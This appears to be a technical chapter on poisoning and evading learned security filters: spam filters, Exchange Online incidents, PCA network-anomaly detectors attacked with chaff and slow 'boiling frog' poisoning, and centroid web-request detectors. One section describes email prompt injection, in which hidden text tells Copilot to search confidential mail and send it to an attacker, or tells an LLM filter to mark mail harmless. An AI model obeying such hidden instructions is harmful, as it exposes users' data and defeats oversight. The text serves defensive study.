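Bursztein also warns against giving too much weight to the errors that users report. The right weight is hard to choose because these reports are also the best evidence of the filter's mistakes. If a service discounts them heavily, it will be slower to notice a new scam, and the filter will learn more from its own verdicts.

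People can also file false reports to harm others. Bursztein's examples are from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a black-market post discussed how to "use Google" against a competitor. The equivalent in email would be to report a rival's newsletters as spam until the filter blocked them. Bursztein advises services to check whether reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty.

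### Testing a new model before it takes over

Because some false labels will get through, Bursztein recommends testing each newly trained classifier before release. In a "dark launch", the new classifier runs beside the old one on the same live traffic, but its verdicts don't affect anyone's mail. Engineers then examine where the two disagree. They can also try the new classifier on a small share of the traffic or on old data.

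Another test uses a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal content with carefully checked labels. The new classifier must classify these correctly before it goes into service.

The two tests catch different problems. A dark launch uses current mail and can reveal that the new classifier accepts ten times as many messages from one group of senders as before. It cannot determine whether those messages are legitimate, so someone has to check. The golden dataset is correctly labelled, but it covers only the messages in it. If spammers have taught the classifier to accept one particular advertisement, the dataset may contain nothing similar. RONI, the defence for SpamBayes that tests the effect of each training message, had the same weakness against focused attacks.

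Testing a new classifier also takes time, which is a disadvantage when a campaign changes by the hour. A reputation system helps because it can react to the first reports during the testing.

### Exchange Online's false positives

A learned filter can start blocking legitimate mail without any attack. Microsoft had two such incidents in April 2025, and a similar one in February 2026 that it traced to a rule for web addresses:

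| Dates | What went wrong | Cause given by Microsoft | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 April 2025 | The filter treated legitimate Adobe emails as spam, and users received warnings about Adobe links | A machine-learning model | Microsoft changed the model's logic and rechecked the links |
| 25 April–1 May 2025 | Mail from Gmail accounts went to the junk folder | A machine-learning model | Microsoft went back to the previous model |
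| 5–12 February 2026 | Legitimate mail went into quarantine as phishing | An updated rule for web addresses | Microsoft released the messages |

Microsoft said both incidents in 2025 happened because the legitimate messages were similar to messages used in spam attacks. Its statements appear in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* and *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Neither mentions an attacker, but the effect on users was what someone carrying out an availability attack would want.

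The Adobe error also exposed confidential documents. After Microsoft's software wrongly flagged links to Adobe's document service as malicious, people submitted them to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files and links to see what they do. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies ended up on ANY.RUN, which made the analyses private to stop the leak.

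In the Gmail case, Microsoft reverted the faulty model to the earlier working version, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) also reports. Reverting a model requires a saved copy of the old version and discards whatever the new one had correctly learned about recent spam. While the problem lasted, administrators could write rules to let Gmail messages through, but a rule that accepts everything from Gmail also accepts spam from Gmail accounts.

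A dark launch should reveal a sudden rise in blocked mail from a sender as large as Gmail. In its statements, Microsoft did not say whether it had dark-launched the new model. It said only that it was looking for ways to improve detection and reduce false positives.

The 2026 incident suggests that using rules instead of learned models would not prevent such failures. In its service notice, *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft blamed an updated rule meant to identify more sophisticated spam and phishing. During the incident, the company blamed its "ever-evolving criteria" for identifying suspicious messages, as quoted by Okemwa (2026) in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. The incident lasted seven and a half days, longer than either of the two in 2025. Rules, like models, have to change as spam changes, and a change to either can affect many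 users at once.

### Altered characters and RETVec

Spammers can hide a word from a classifier, while keeping it ordinary-looking to the recipient, by replacing letters with similar ones from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a", or by inserting invisible characters.

In 2023, Google announced that Gmail had begun using RETVec (Resilient and Efficient Text Vectorizer), a new program that turns text into numbers. RETVec encodes the characters of each word instead of looking up the whole word in a vocabulary. A small neural network with about 200,000 adjustable numbers then turns the encoded characters into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. Google trained this network on deliberately altered text using metric learning, which teaches a network to give similar items similar vectors. "Prescripti0n", spelled with a zero, should therefore get a vector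 close to that of "prescription", so what the spam classifier has learned about one should also apply to the other.

The 4-grams in Sculley and Wachman's spam filter gave some protection against misspellings, because they could still match the part of the word left intact. RETVec goes further by learning which alterations to ignore. It works with any language and any character in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, and the text needs no preparation first.

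According to Google, replacing the old program with RETVec raised the Gmail classifier's spam detection rate by 38% and reduced its false positive rate by 19.4%. If the classifier had wrongly blocked 1,000 legitimate messages before, it would now block 806. The 38% figure probably applies only to this classifier, which works alongside Gmail's other defences, because a filter that already caught nearly all spam could not improve that much. The old detection rate must have been at most about 72% if the increase was relative, or at most 62% if it was in percentage points.

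RETVec also cut the model's use of Google's special processors by 83%, mainly because it allowed a smaller classifier. But it should do little against the good-word attack, because that attack adds ordinary words with normal spelling.

Invisible characters later appeared in a large campaign against Exchange Online users. Microsoft (2026) found emails offering business loans in which the sender had split words such as "funding" with an invisible character. A program that breaks text into familiar pieces might then produce "fun", an unknown character and "ding". Microsoft counted about 21,000 messages with such characters on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign reached 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and the sender used the trick heavily until mid-May, almost entirely on weekdays.

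The sender also made reputation less useful. The mail came from hundreds of disposable domains with names such as "digitalcapitalboost", but it passed through ActiveCampaign, a marketing service that many legitimate companies use. Most of the links also went through ActiveCampaign's domains. Blocking the service would have blocked those companies' mail too.

Even so, other parts of Microsoft's defences flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. These parts included reputation checks, classifiers and software that takes a picture of the message and reads the text from it. This supports Bursztein's argument for combining several methods, although Microsoft does not say how many messages each part would have caught alone.

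A filter can remove the invisible characters before classification, which restores the word "funding". It can also treat them as strong evidence of spam, because ordinary mail rarely contains them. The first version of Microsoft's rule for detecting them produced false positives on messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

### Language models and hidden instructions

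Mail filters now use language models in several ways. The Gmail classifier that uses RETVec is a Transformer, the type of neural network on which large language models are based. Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, announced that Microsoft was expanding its language-based detection to deal with phishing, while attackers were also using generative AI.

Microsoft also uses an AI agent to assess messages that customers report as phishing. The agent returns a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language, according to a product notice from Microsoft (2025). This could help with the shortage of reliable labels, since an agent can examine far more reports than human analysts. But if its verdicts are used for training, its mistakes can become false labels.

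Microsoft discovered the loan campaign while looking for emails that used invisible characters for another purpose, to hide instructions to AI systems. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and may follow instructions in the material. Researchers call this prompt injection. Microsoft calls it "cross-prompt injection" when the instructions come from outside content, such as a shared file, rather than from the user.

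These emails usually target the recipient's AI assistant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains how the attack works with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, without the recipient having to click on anything. The attacker hides text in an email or an attachment. Microsoft's search system indexes it along with the rest of the mailbox, and Copilot may later retrieve it when the user asks a question. The hidden text might tell Copilot to search for confidential messages and send them to the attacker.

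In 2026, Microsoft added a check for such messages to the more comprehensive versions of Defender for Office 365. According to a Microsoft notice, the filter classifies them as "High Confidence Phish" and quarantines them before AI systems can process them. In November, Microsoft reported that Defender had caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*). That is about 350 a day, very few compared with the loan campaign's millions, but one successful message could expose much of what an assistant can read. The count excludes any attempts that Defender missed.

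A language model inside the filter reads the same untrusted text as the assistant, so an attacker could also include instructions for the filter, such as telling it to classify the message as harmless. Quarantine protects the assistant only if the filter detects the attack first. Checking separately for hidden text, or removing it before the model reads the message, would reduce the risk to both.

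## A backbone traffic detector and slow poisoning

The operators of backbone networks, which carry traffic over long-distance links between cities, want to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a computer with so much traffic that legitimate users can't reach it. Mail services can learn from users' reports, but nobody labels backbone traffic. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) describes an anomaly detector that trains on a week of unlabelled traffic.

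This detector learns online in the broad sense, because the operator retrains it, typically every week. Anyone who sends traffic through the network contributes to the training data. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel showed that an attacker can use this to hide a later attack, either by adding extra traffic for one week or by adding smaller amounts over many weeks.

### From link volumes to an alarm

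A backbone consists of a small number of nodes and the links between them. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another. Measuring every flow separately takes a lot of resources, so the detector uses only the total volume on each link, which routers already report.

Each link carries many flows, and a spike in one may be hard to see in the link's total traffic. But the spike appears on every link along the flow's route at the same time, so the detector examines all the links together. It treats the traffic volumes in each time interval as a point with one coordinate per link.

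Most normal variation follows a few patterns, such as the rise in traffic during the day. The detector finds them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Let Y be a table with one row per interval and one column per link, after subtracting each link's average. The first direction is

v₁ = the v of length 1 that maximises ‖Yv‖

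Each further direction is at right angles to those before it and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variation on more than 40 links in the two networks they studied. They used the first four to describe normal traffic.

For a new interval with volumes y, the detector removes whatever these directions can explain:

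r = (I − PPᵀ)(y − ȳ)

Here ȳ contains the links' averages, the columns of P are the normal directions, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder r is called the residual. The detector raises an alarm if

‖r‖² > δ²

A formula called the Q-statistic sets the threshold δ² from the variation left over in the training data. If the data fit the formula's assumptions, only one normal interval in 1,000 should exceed the threshold at the 99.9% level.

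The first results were good. In one week of traffic on the European backbone of the US company Sprint, the detector found all 9 large anomalies and raised 1 false alarm in 999 normal intervals. In a second week, it found 7 of 11 with no false alarms. On Abilene, a US research network, it found 5 of 6 with 10 false alarms. The list of true anomalies came from another statistical method, which sometimes made mistakes.

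Lakhina and colleagues also noted that an anomaly of a given size is harder to detect in a flow whose volume varies a lot. The normal directions tend to line up with such flows, so more of the anomaly counts as normal variation. An attacker can therefore make anomalies in a flow harder to detect by making the flow's volume vary more.

### How extra traffic turns the main direction

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic rises and falls together. The traffic on each link has a variance of 100, and the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together, is also 100. The main direction is then (1, 1), meaning that a rise on one link normally comes with an equal rise on the other.

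An attacker now adds useless traffic, known as chaff, to link 2. It amounts to about 24.5 units in a random half of the intervals and nothing in the rest, which adds 150 to that link's variance. After retraining, the main direction is (1, 2):

| | Before the chaff | After the chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on link 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Variance on link 2 | 100 | 250 |
| Covariance | 100 | 100 |
| Main direction | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
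| Squared residual when link 2 is 30 units above average | 450 | 180 |

With a threshold of 200, the detector would catch the 30-unit jump before the poisoning and miss it afterwards. The chaff also makes the later attack harder to detect by raising the average volume on link 2 and by leaving more unexplained variation, which raises the threshold.

The chaff has to vary to have this effect on the main direction. A constant amount in every interval would only raise the average, which PCA subtracts before computing directions.

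### Three levels of knowledge

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this kind of poisoning and a defence against it. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the experiments at greater length. The attacker plans to send a denial-of-service attack along one flow and controls either a router at the node where that flow enters or some customers' computers there. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or remove other people's, and doesn't falsify the routers' reports, since contradictions between neighbouring nodes could reveal the attack. The attacker wants the detector to produce false negatives, so this is an integrity attack.

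The researchers compared three attackers with different amounts of information:

- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic and switches a fixed amount of chaff on and off at random, as in the two-link example.
- The locally informed attacker can measure the traffic on the link where the flow enters the network, and adds chaff when that traffic is already high.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could know this much, but the case indicates how bad the damage could get.

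The locally informed attacker's chaff in interval t is

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ

where x(t) is the current volume on the entry link, α is usually its average, and θ controls the strength of the attack. If the average is 100 units and θ is 1, the attacker adds 10 units when the volume is 110 and 30 when it is 130. This exaggerates peaks that already exist.

For the globally informed attacker, the researchers simplified the problem to

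maximise ‖(Y + A)q‖, with total chaff at most θ

The table A lists the chaff on each link in each interval, and q marks the links that the target flow uses. The best solution puts all the chaff on the target flow's own links, rather than adding it to one of the huge flows that dominate the normal directions. An attacker who controls only the entry node can already send chaff along that route, and lacks only knowledge of the best times to send it.

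### One week of poisoning on Abilene

The researchers tested the attacks on traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, which then had 12 nodes and 15 links. The detector had 54 features, counting both directions of each link plus one entry link and one exit link per node. The network had 144 flows, including those that entered and left at the same node, and each week had 2,016 five-minute intervals.

They trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next, choosing two weeks in which it worked especially well. They poisoned each flow in turn and then simulated an attack on it in every interval of the test week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. It missed 28% when a locally informed attacker raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%. A globally informed attacker made it miss 38% with the same increase, and over 90% with about 30% more traffic. The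 uninformed attacker was the least successful.

After the 10% increase, the detector still caught 72% of the locally informed attacker's floods. A single attack therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of going undetected, compared with one in 27 before the poisoning. Changing the alarm threshold would not solve the problem, because poisoning worsens the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. With 20% extra traffic, the detector's average performance was close to random guessing.

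An earlier report on the same project, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gives slightly different figures. In it, the detector missed 4% of attacks before poisoning and 24% after a 10% increase. The report also found that using more directions to describe normal traffic does not protect the detector.

A few flows were vulnerable without poisoning. The two between Chicago and Los Angeles were so closely aligned with the normal directions that an attack along them left only a small residual. Poisoning made most of the other flows vulnerable as well.

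### Slow poisoning over many weeks

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention. An attacker who plans well ahead for an event such as an election or a major sports final can start with much less chaff and increase it every week. The researchers named this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly.

The attack exploits the way the operator selects training data. At the end of each week, the operator discards every interval in which the current detector raised an alarm and trains the next detector on the rest. This is meant to keep attacks out of the training data, but the current detector decides what counts as an attack. The poisoning proceeds as follows:

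1. The first detector trains on clean traffic.
2. In the second week, the attacker adds a little chaff. Most of it causes no alarm, so it stays in the training data.
3. The next detector's normal directions lean slightly towards the target flow, and it tolerates slightly more chaff.
4. The attacker adds more the following week, and most of that stays in too.
5. When the directions have turned far enough, the attacker stops the chaff and launches the real attack.

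Nelson compares four schedules, in which the average traffic on the affected links grows by a constant factor each week. The totals in the table follow from compounding these factors:

| Weekly growth factor | Total rise after 3 weeks | Total rise after 10 weeks | Effect on missed attacks | Chaff discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3% | 10% | Large increase, but only after many weeks | About 5% |
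| 1.02 | 6% | 22% | Large increase, but only after many weeks | About 5% |
| 1.05 | 16% | 63% | 50% missed after 3 weeks | About 5% |
| 1.15 | 52% | 305% | More than 70% missed after 3 weeks | More at first, about 5% after a month |

The last column shows why discarding suspect intervals helps so little. On the three slower schedules, about 95% of the chaff passed into the next training set every week. On the fastest schedule, the first detectors rejected a larger share, but enough got through to corrupt the detectors trained after them. After a month, the detector rejected no more than it did on the slower schedules, although the attacker was sending far more.

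Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with the one-week attack, which had to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half the attacks. Three weeks of 5% growth add up to almost 16%, so the slow attack needs nearly as large an increase overall. Its advantage is that traffic doesn't jump by a large amount in any single week. If the chaff raised traffic by only 1% a week, an operator might easily mistake it for ordinary growth.

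These experiments used simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The researchers generated traffic with stable daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless anomalies. They argue that this is the easiest setting for the detector, so the detector is unlikely to be safer on real traffic. That is reasonable, but the number of weeks an attack would take on a real network is uncertain, and the comparison with the one-week attack mixes simulated and real data.

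An operator could train on several months of traffic instead of a week, so that each week's chaff has less influence, but the detector would also adapt more slowly to legitimate changes. In 2011, Huang and colleagues still described secure retraining as an open problem.

### ANTIDOTE

Removing chaff is difficult if the detector that selects the data is already poisoned. The Berkeley group had defended SpamBayes by testing each message's effect before training on it. For the traffic detector, they kept all the data and changed the learning method so that unusual intervals have less influence. The resulting method, ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with estimates that a minority of bad data cannot change much.

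PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by variance, which squares every deviation. A few extreme values can therefore outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

Suppose nine readings are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their standard deviation is 1.2, and their MAD is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to 16.8, but the MAD is still 1. An attacker must control half of the data to push the MAD to an arbitrary value, and no measure of spread requires a larger share.

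PCA can compute its directions exactly and quickly, but there is no equally efficient method for the MAD. ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, devised by Christophe Croux and colleagues. The search starts with one direction w and combines it with each link's axis e in turn:

w(φ) = cos(φ)·w + sin(φ)·e

It tries a range of angles φ, keeps the one along which the data have the largest MAD, and repeats with a narrower range. After finding a direction, it removes the variation along it and searches for the next. ANTIDOTE also replaces the average of the data with a type of median, so that chaff cannot easily move the centre.

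The alarm threshold needed changing too. The Q-statistic assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the real ones included more extreme values. Combined with the robust directions, it set the threshold so low that the detector flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and sets the threshold at

c + b·k

where c is the median of the squared residuals, b measures their spread using the MAD, and k depends on the false positive rate the operator will accept. Since c and b are both robust, an attacker can't raise the threshold much by adding a few large residuals.

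With ANTIDOTE, poisoning generally caused about half as many missed attacks as with PCA at the same level of chaff, which would be roughly 14% instead of 28% for the locally informed attacker at 10% chaff. In the slow attack, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks of growth at 1% or 2% a week.

Nelson compares the detectors across all thresholds using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 minus the ranking error from the TREC spam trials. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE's average AUC was slightly lower than PCA's. At 5% chaff, ANTIDOTE's was higher, and it stayed fairly stable as chaff increased, while PCA's kept falling. At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE did better on most of the 144 flows, and PCA was ahead only on flows where both did very well.

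ANTIDOTE therefore performs only slightly worse than PCA on clean traffic, and the test may even overstate the difference, because the researchers chose weeks that suited PCA. Its advantage under attack is less certain, because they designed the chaff to defeat PCA, and an attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would choose a different attack. The globally informed attack was by far the most effective against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE, probably because the researchers had not optimised it for the new detector.

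The random on–off attack worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, though it did much less damage than the informed attacks did to PCA. Adding chaff to half of the intervals splits the data into two groups of similar size, and the median doesn't show which group is normal.

### Criticism of PCA detectors

*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) showed that the original detector could fail without any attacker. The researchers tested it on a week of traffic from Abilene and another from Géant, a European research network. They used the original code, and one of them, Christophe Diot, had helped design the detector. They measured how widely traffic was spread over different addresses and ports instead of its volume, as a later version of the method does.

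The results depended heavily on how many directions the operator treated as normal. With Géant's traffic grouped by entry router, the false positive rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of directions varied between two and six. With the traffic grouped by entry link, going from six to eight directions raised the rate from 9.2% to 31.6%. The rule that Lakhina and colleagues had used to choose the number of directions was unreliable, and for one version of the Abilene data it gave zero. Ringberg and colleagues attribute the good early results partly to the designers' familiarity with their method and data.

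Ringberg and colleagues also found accidental poisoning. On 15 November 2005, an outage left 75 of Géant's 77 entry links without traffic, but the detector raised alarms for fewer than 13% of the links. The training data included the outage, which caused so much variation that the detector learned it as part of the normal directions. They recommend removing large anomalies before training, but warn that medium-sized ones could get past a coarse filter and still distort the result, a weakness the slow attack also depends on.

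Even after a correct alarm, an operator might not know where to look, because PCA identifies an unusual time interval rather than an unusual flow. Lakhina and colleagues had reported good results in tracing anomalies to flows, but in the later study the usual tracing method attributed 70% of Géant's alarms to a single router.

*Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May, 2009) reports worse results on three weeks of traffic from a Swiss network. To catch 90% of the anomalies, the detector also raised false alarms in 49% of normal cases. With no false alarms, it caught only 15%. This detector applied PCA to 28 measurements from one link rather than to volumes on many links, so the figures don't directly apply to the original detector.

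Brauckhoff and colleagues traced the problem mainly to PCA treating each interval as unrelated to the one before, although traffic at 10:15 is usually similar to traffic at 10:00. Subtracting the daily and weekly patterns and keeping the average near zero raised detection to over 95%, with false alarms at 22%. At one measurement every 15 minutes, that would still mean about 20 false alarms a day. They proposed replacing PCA with a related method, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which accounts for how each measurement depends on earlier ones. Nelson suggested testing whether an attacker could poison that method too.

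It is unclear whether any network operator uses the original detector today. Anukool Lakhina presented a version based on more detailed flow records to network operators in Mumbai and asked for their feedback (slides for *Mining Anomalies in Network-Wide Flow Data*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2006). But the published tests used recorded or simulated traffic, and they do not show that any operator relied on the detector in daily work. The Berkeley researchers returned to it in a book chapter, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), as an example of how an attacker can poison an anomaly detector.

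## Online centroid detectors and how much data an attacker needs

The experiments on the backbone detector, including the slow poisoning over many weeks, measured how well particular attacks worked, so they could not rule out a cleverer attack that needs less traffic. For a simpler anomaly detector, researchers have calculated the least data an attacker would need to succeed.

An online centroid detector treats everything inside a sphere as normal. The attacker wants it to accept one particular harmful item, so this is a poisoning attack on integrity. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of such attacks to the design of virus and intrusion detectors in the mid-2000s.

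### A centre and a radius

The detector represents each item as a point x and computes the mean of n training points, called the centroid or centre:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

It raises an alarm if a new point lies farther than a radius r from the centre:

‖x − c‖ > r

If a new point is inside the sphere, the detector accepts it and recalculates the centre. Otherwise, it discards the point. The detector therefore learns online in the strict sense, without labels, and only from points it has accepted. The radius stays fixed until the operator changes it, usually after looking at false alarms.

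Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, applied this method to web requests, the messages that browsers send to a web server. Attackers can put code in a request to exploit a flaw in the server's software. The detector counts every overlapping sequence of three bytes, much like the 4-grams in Sculley and Wachman's spam filter. Each of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences is one dimension of the feature space. The detector scales every point to the same length, because differences in request length would otherwise make it inaccurate.

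### Dragging the centre

Suppose the harmful request lies outside the sphere, at distance D from its boundary. The attacker has to move the centre by D towards the request. The detector discards poison points outside the sphere, so the best place for one is on the boundary, in the direction of the harmful request.

Such a point lies r ahead of the centre. If the detector keeps all its past data, the first poison point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the centre has moved

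r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n)

To move it by D, the attacker therefore needs at least

i = n(e^(D/r) − 1)

If the detector instead gives each new point a constant weight of 1/n, as though it had a window of n points, every poison point moves the centre by r/n. The attacker then needs

i = nD/r

The table compares the two for n = 1,000:

| Distance D | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a window of 1,000 |
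|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | About 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5r | About 147,400 | 5,000 |

These figures agree closely with the exact theorems. When the detector keeps everything, the logarithm slightly overstates the attacker's progress, but at 3r the exact sum requires only about ten more points. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state, can create any point in the feature space and sends all the traffic. They consider the first assumption realistic because someone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same centre.

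An attacker needs many poison points to reach a distant target if the detector keeps all its data, but Huang and colleagues point out that such a detector also becomes less and less able to adapt to legitimate changes. After 100,000 requests, it needs another 100,000 to move its centre halfway to a new normal. A window of 1,000 requests can fill with the new kind after 1,000, if the detector accepts them, but an attacker can also move its centre faster. A longer window is a compromise, since an attacker needs ten times as many poison points when the window holds ten times as many points.

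Retraining less often also makes the attack harder. Suppose a detector keeps all its data and recalculates its centre once a day. All the poisoned points sent that day must lie within r of the same centre, so the centre moves by less than r however many the attacker sends. Moving it by 3r therefore takes at least four retrainings. With four, the attacker needs 255,000 points instead of 19,100, and with ten, the attacker needs about 34,400.

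### Which old request to drop

A detector with a real window has to remove an old point, x_old, whenever it adds a new one:

c ← c + (x − x_old)/n

Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for choosing that point:

| Rule | What the detector removes | The attacker's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average-out | A point equal to the current mean | Exactly r/n per poison point |
| Random-out | A stored point chosen at random | r/n per poison point on average |
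| Oldest-out | The oldest stored point | Also roughly linear |
| Nearest-out | The stored point most similar to the new one | Linear in simulations |

The formula nD/r is exact for average-out, which needs to store only the centre. The attack can be easier for oldest-out, which is probably the most natural choice. The oldest points lie behind the moving centre, so removing one pushes the centre further forward than removing an average point. In the example with n = 1,000 and D = 3r, the attacker needs about 1,670 points instead of 3,000. Kloft and Laskov argue only informally about oldest-out, and conclude that the attack is about as easy as for average-out.

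In simulations with 100 stored points, Kloft and Laskov's attack moved the centre at a steady rate under nearest-out, even though this rule looks safer because it preserves the variety of the stored data. They considered each stored point in turn and worked out which new point would replace it and move the centre furthest. They then added the best of these new points and repeated the calculation. The centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with many dimensions it moved faster than under average-out.

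They also tried this attack on real web requests, using 250 stored requests and 20 exploits (inputs that take advantage of a software flaw). Replacing between 2% and 35% of the stored requests was enough to get an exploit accepted. The attack progressed about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, partly because many points in the feature space do not correspond to any real request.

Finding the request closest to a chosen point is computationally very hard in general. Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem by joining pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. An attacker can put the combined pieces in a part of the request that the server ignores, but their total length may attract attention.

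### When most of the traffic is harmless

An attacker rarely sends all the traffic. Suppose that a fraction ν of the requests come from the attacker, and that the rest are harmless and on average lie at the original centre. Under average-out, a poison point pushes the centre forward by r/n. Once the centre has moved a distance D, a harmless request pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the centre moves no further on average than

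D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

The exact theorem also gives the average distance after i requests from both sources:

r · (1 − aᵢ) · ν/(1 − ν), with aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ

As i increases, aᵢ falls towards zero and the distance approaches the limit. With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can move the centre by at most 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3r takes 75% of the traffic. The window size affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself.

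Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the exponential result assumes the attacker can send all the data, and harmless traffic would also pull back the centre of a detector that keeps all its data. The limit applies to the average outcome, and with a small window the centre can move somewhat further by chance.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

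The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every harmless request. In practice, as the centre moves, some harmless requests on the far side fall outside the sphere. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up.

These requests also cause false alarms, which can reveal the attack. Kloft and Laskov propose that the operator set a maximum false positive rate α. If the rate exceeds it, the detector stops learning or returns to an earlier, safe centre. The average movement is then at most

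r · [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r. The proof requires harmless requests to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack.

The operator could measure the false positive rate by storing new traffic for, say, a day before the detector learns from it. But someone has to find out which alarms are false. If the operator counts every alarm, an attacker could send obvious junk to stop the learning and leave the detector out of date.

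### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and used a random sample of 2,950. They generated 69 attacks from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a collection of tools for testing a system's defences. Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 at separating harmless requests from attacks, measured by a version of the AUC that counts only false positive rates below 1%.

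They set the radius so that 0.1% of harmless requests caused an alarm, and measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere. From that distance they calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need. These are four of the twenty results:

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058r | 5.5% |
| AWStats | 0.067r | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097r | 8.8% |
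| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179r | 15.2% |

WebAdmin was the closest of the twenty and WebDAV the farthest. In simulated attacks on the average-out detector, the WebDAV exploit got through when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic but not at 14%. WebAdmin got through at 6% but not at 4.5%. The formula therefore predicted both thresholds well.

Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% to be a reasonable maximum for the false positive rate because it would not interrupt learning too often. Allowing for that maximum lowers the guaranteed thresholds slightly, to about 5.0% for WebAdmin and 14.8% for WebDAV. At the institute's 14,500 requests a day, false alarms could rise from about 15 a day to more than 70 before learning stopped.

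The distances in the table also show that keeping all past data adds little protection against these exploits. For WebDAV, an attacker who sends all the traffic needs 196 poison points against a detector that keeps everything and 179 against one with a window of 1,000. The exponential growth in the number of points needed gives much protection only when the target is several radii away.

### Where the guarantee stops

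Requiring an attacker to control a minimum share of traffic is a strong defence for a popular website, where Kloft and Laskov expect an attack to take a great deal of effort. On a server as quiet as the institute's, 15.2% of the traffic is only about 2,600 extra requests a day, which one computer could easily send. By their formula, an attacker with a 16% share would get the WebDAV exploit accepted after about 3,300 requests, including harmless ones, or roughly five hours of traffic. An attacker could also send the requests at night, when fewer harmless requests pull the centre back.

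An exploit that resembles normal traffic needs even less poison. In a blending attack, the attacker adds bytes to a harmful request so that its byte statistics resemble those of ordinary requests. Blending can evade a detector without any poisoning, but an attacker could also combine the two. If blending halved the WebDAV exploit's distance from the sphere, the share of poison needed in the traffic would fall from 15.2% to about 8.2%.

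The theorems cover a detector with one centre and a fixed radius. They also apply with kernels, functions that compare items as if they were points in another feature space, where a single sphere can correspond to a complicated region of the original space. They do not cover a detector with several centres that move separately. If a detector adjusts its radius to recent data, an attacker can try to enlarge the sphere as well as move it, so Kloft and Laskov have the operator set the radius.

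The guaranteed limit on the centre's movement depends on harmless traffic staying, on average, where it was at the start, but an operator learns online, using a window, because that traffic changes. If it drifts towards an exploit, the attacker doesn't have to move the centre as far, and returning to the old safe centre may bring back false alarms that the update had removed.

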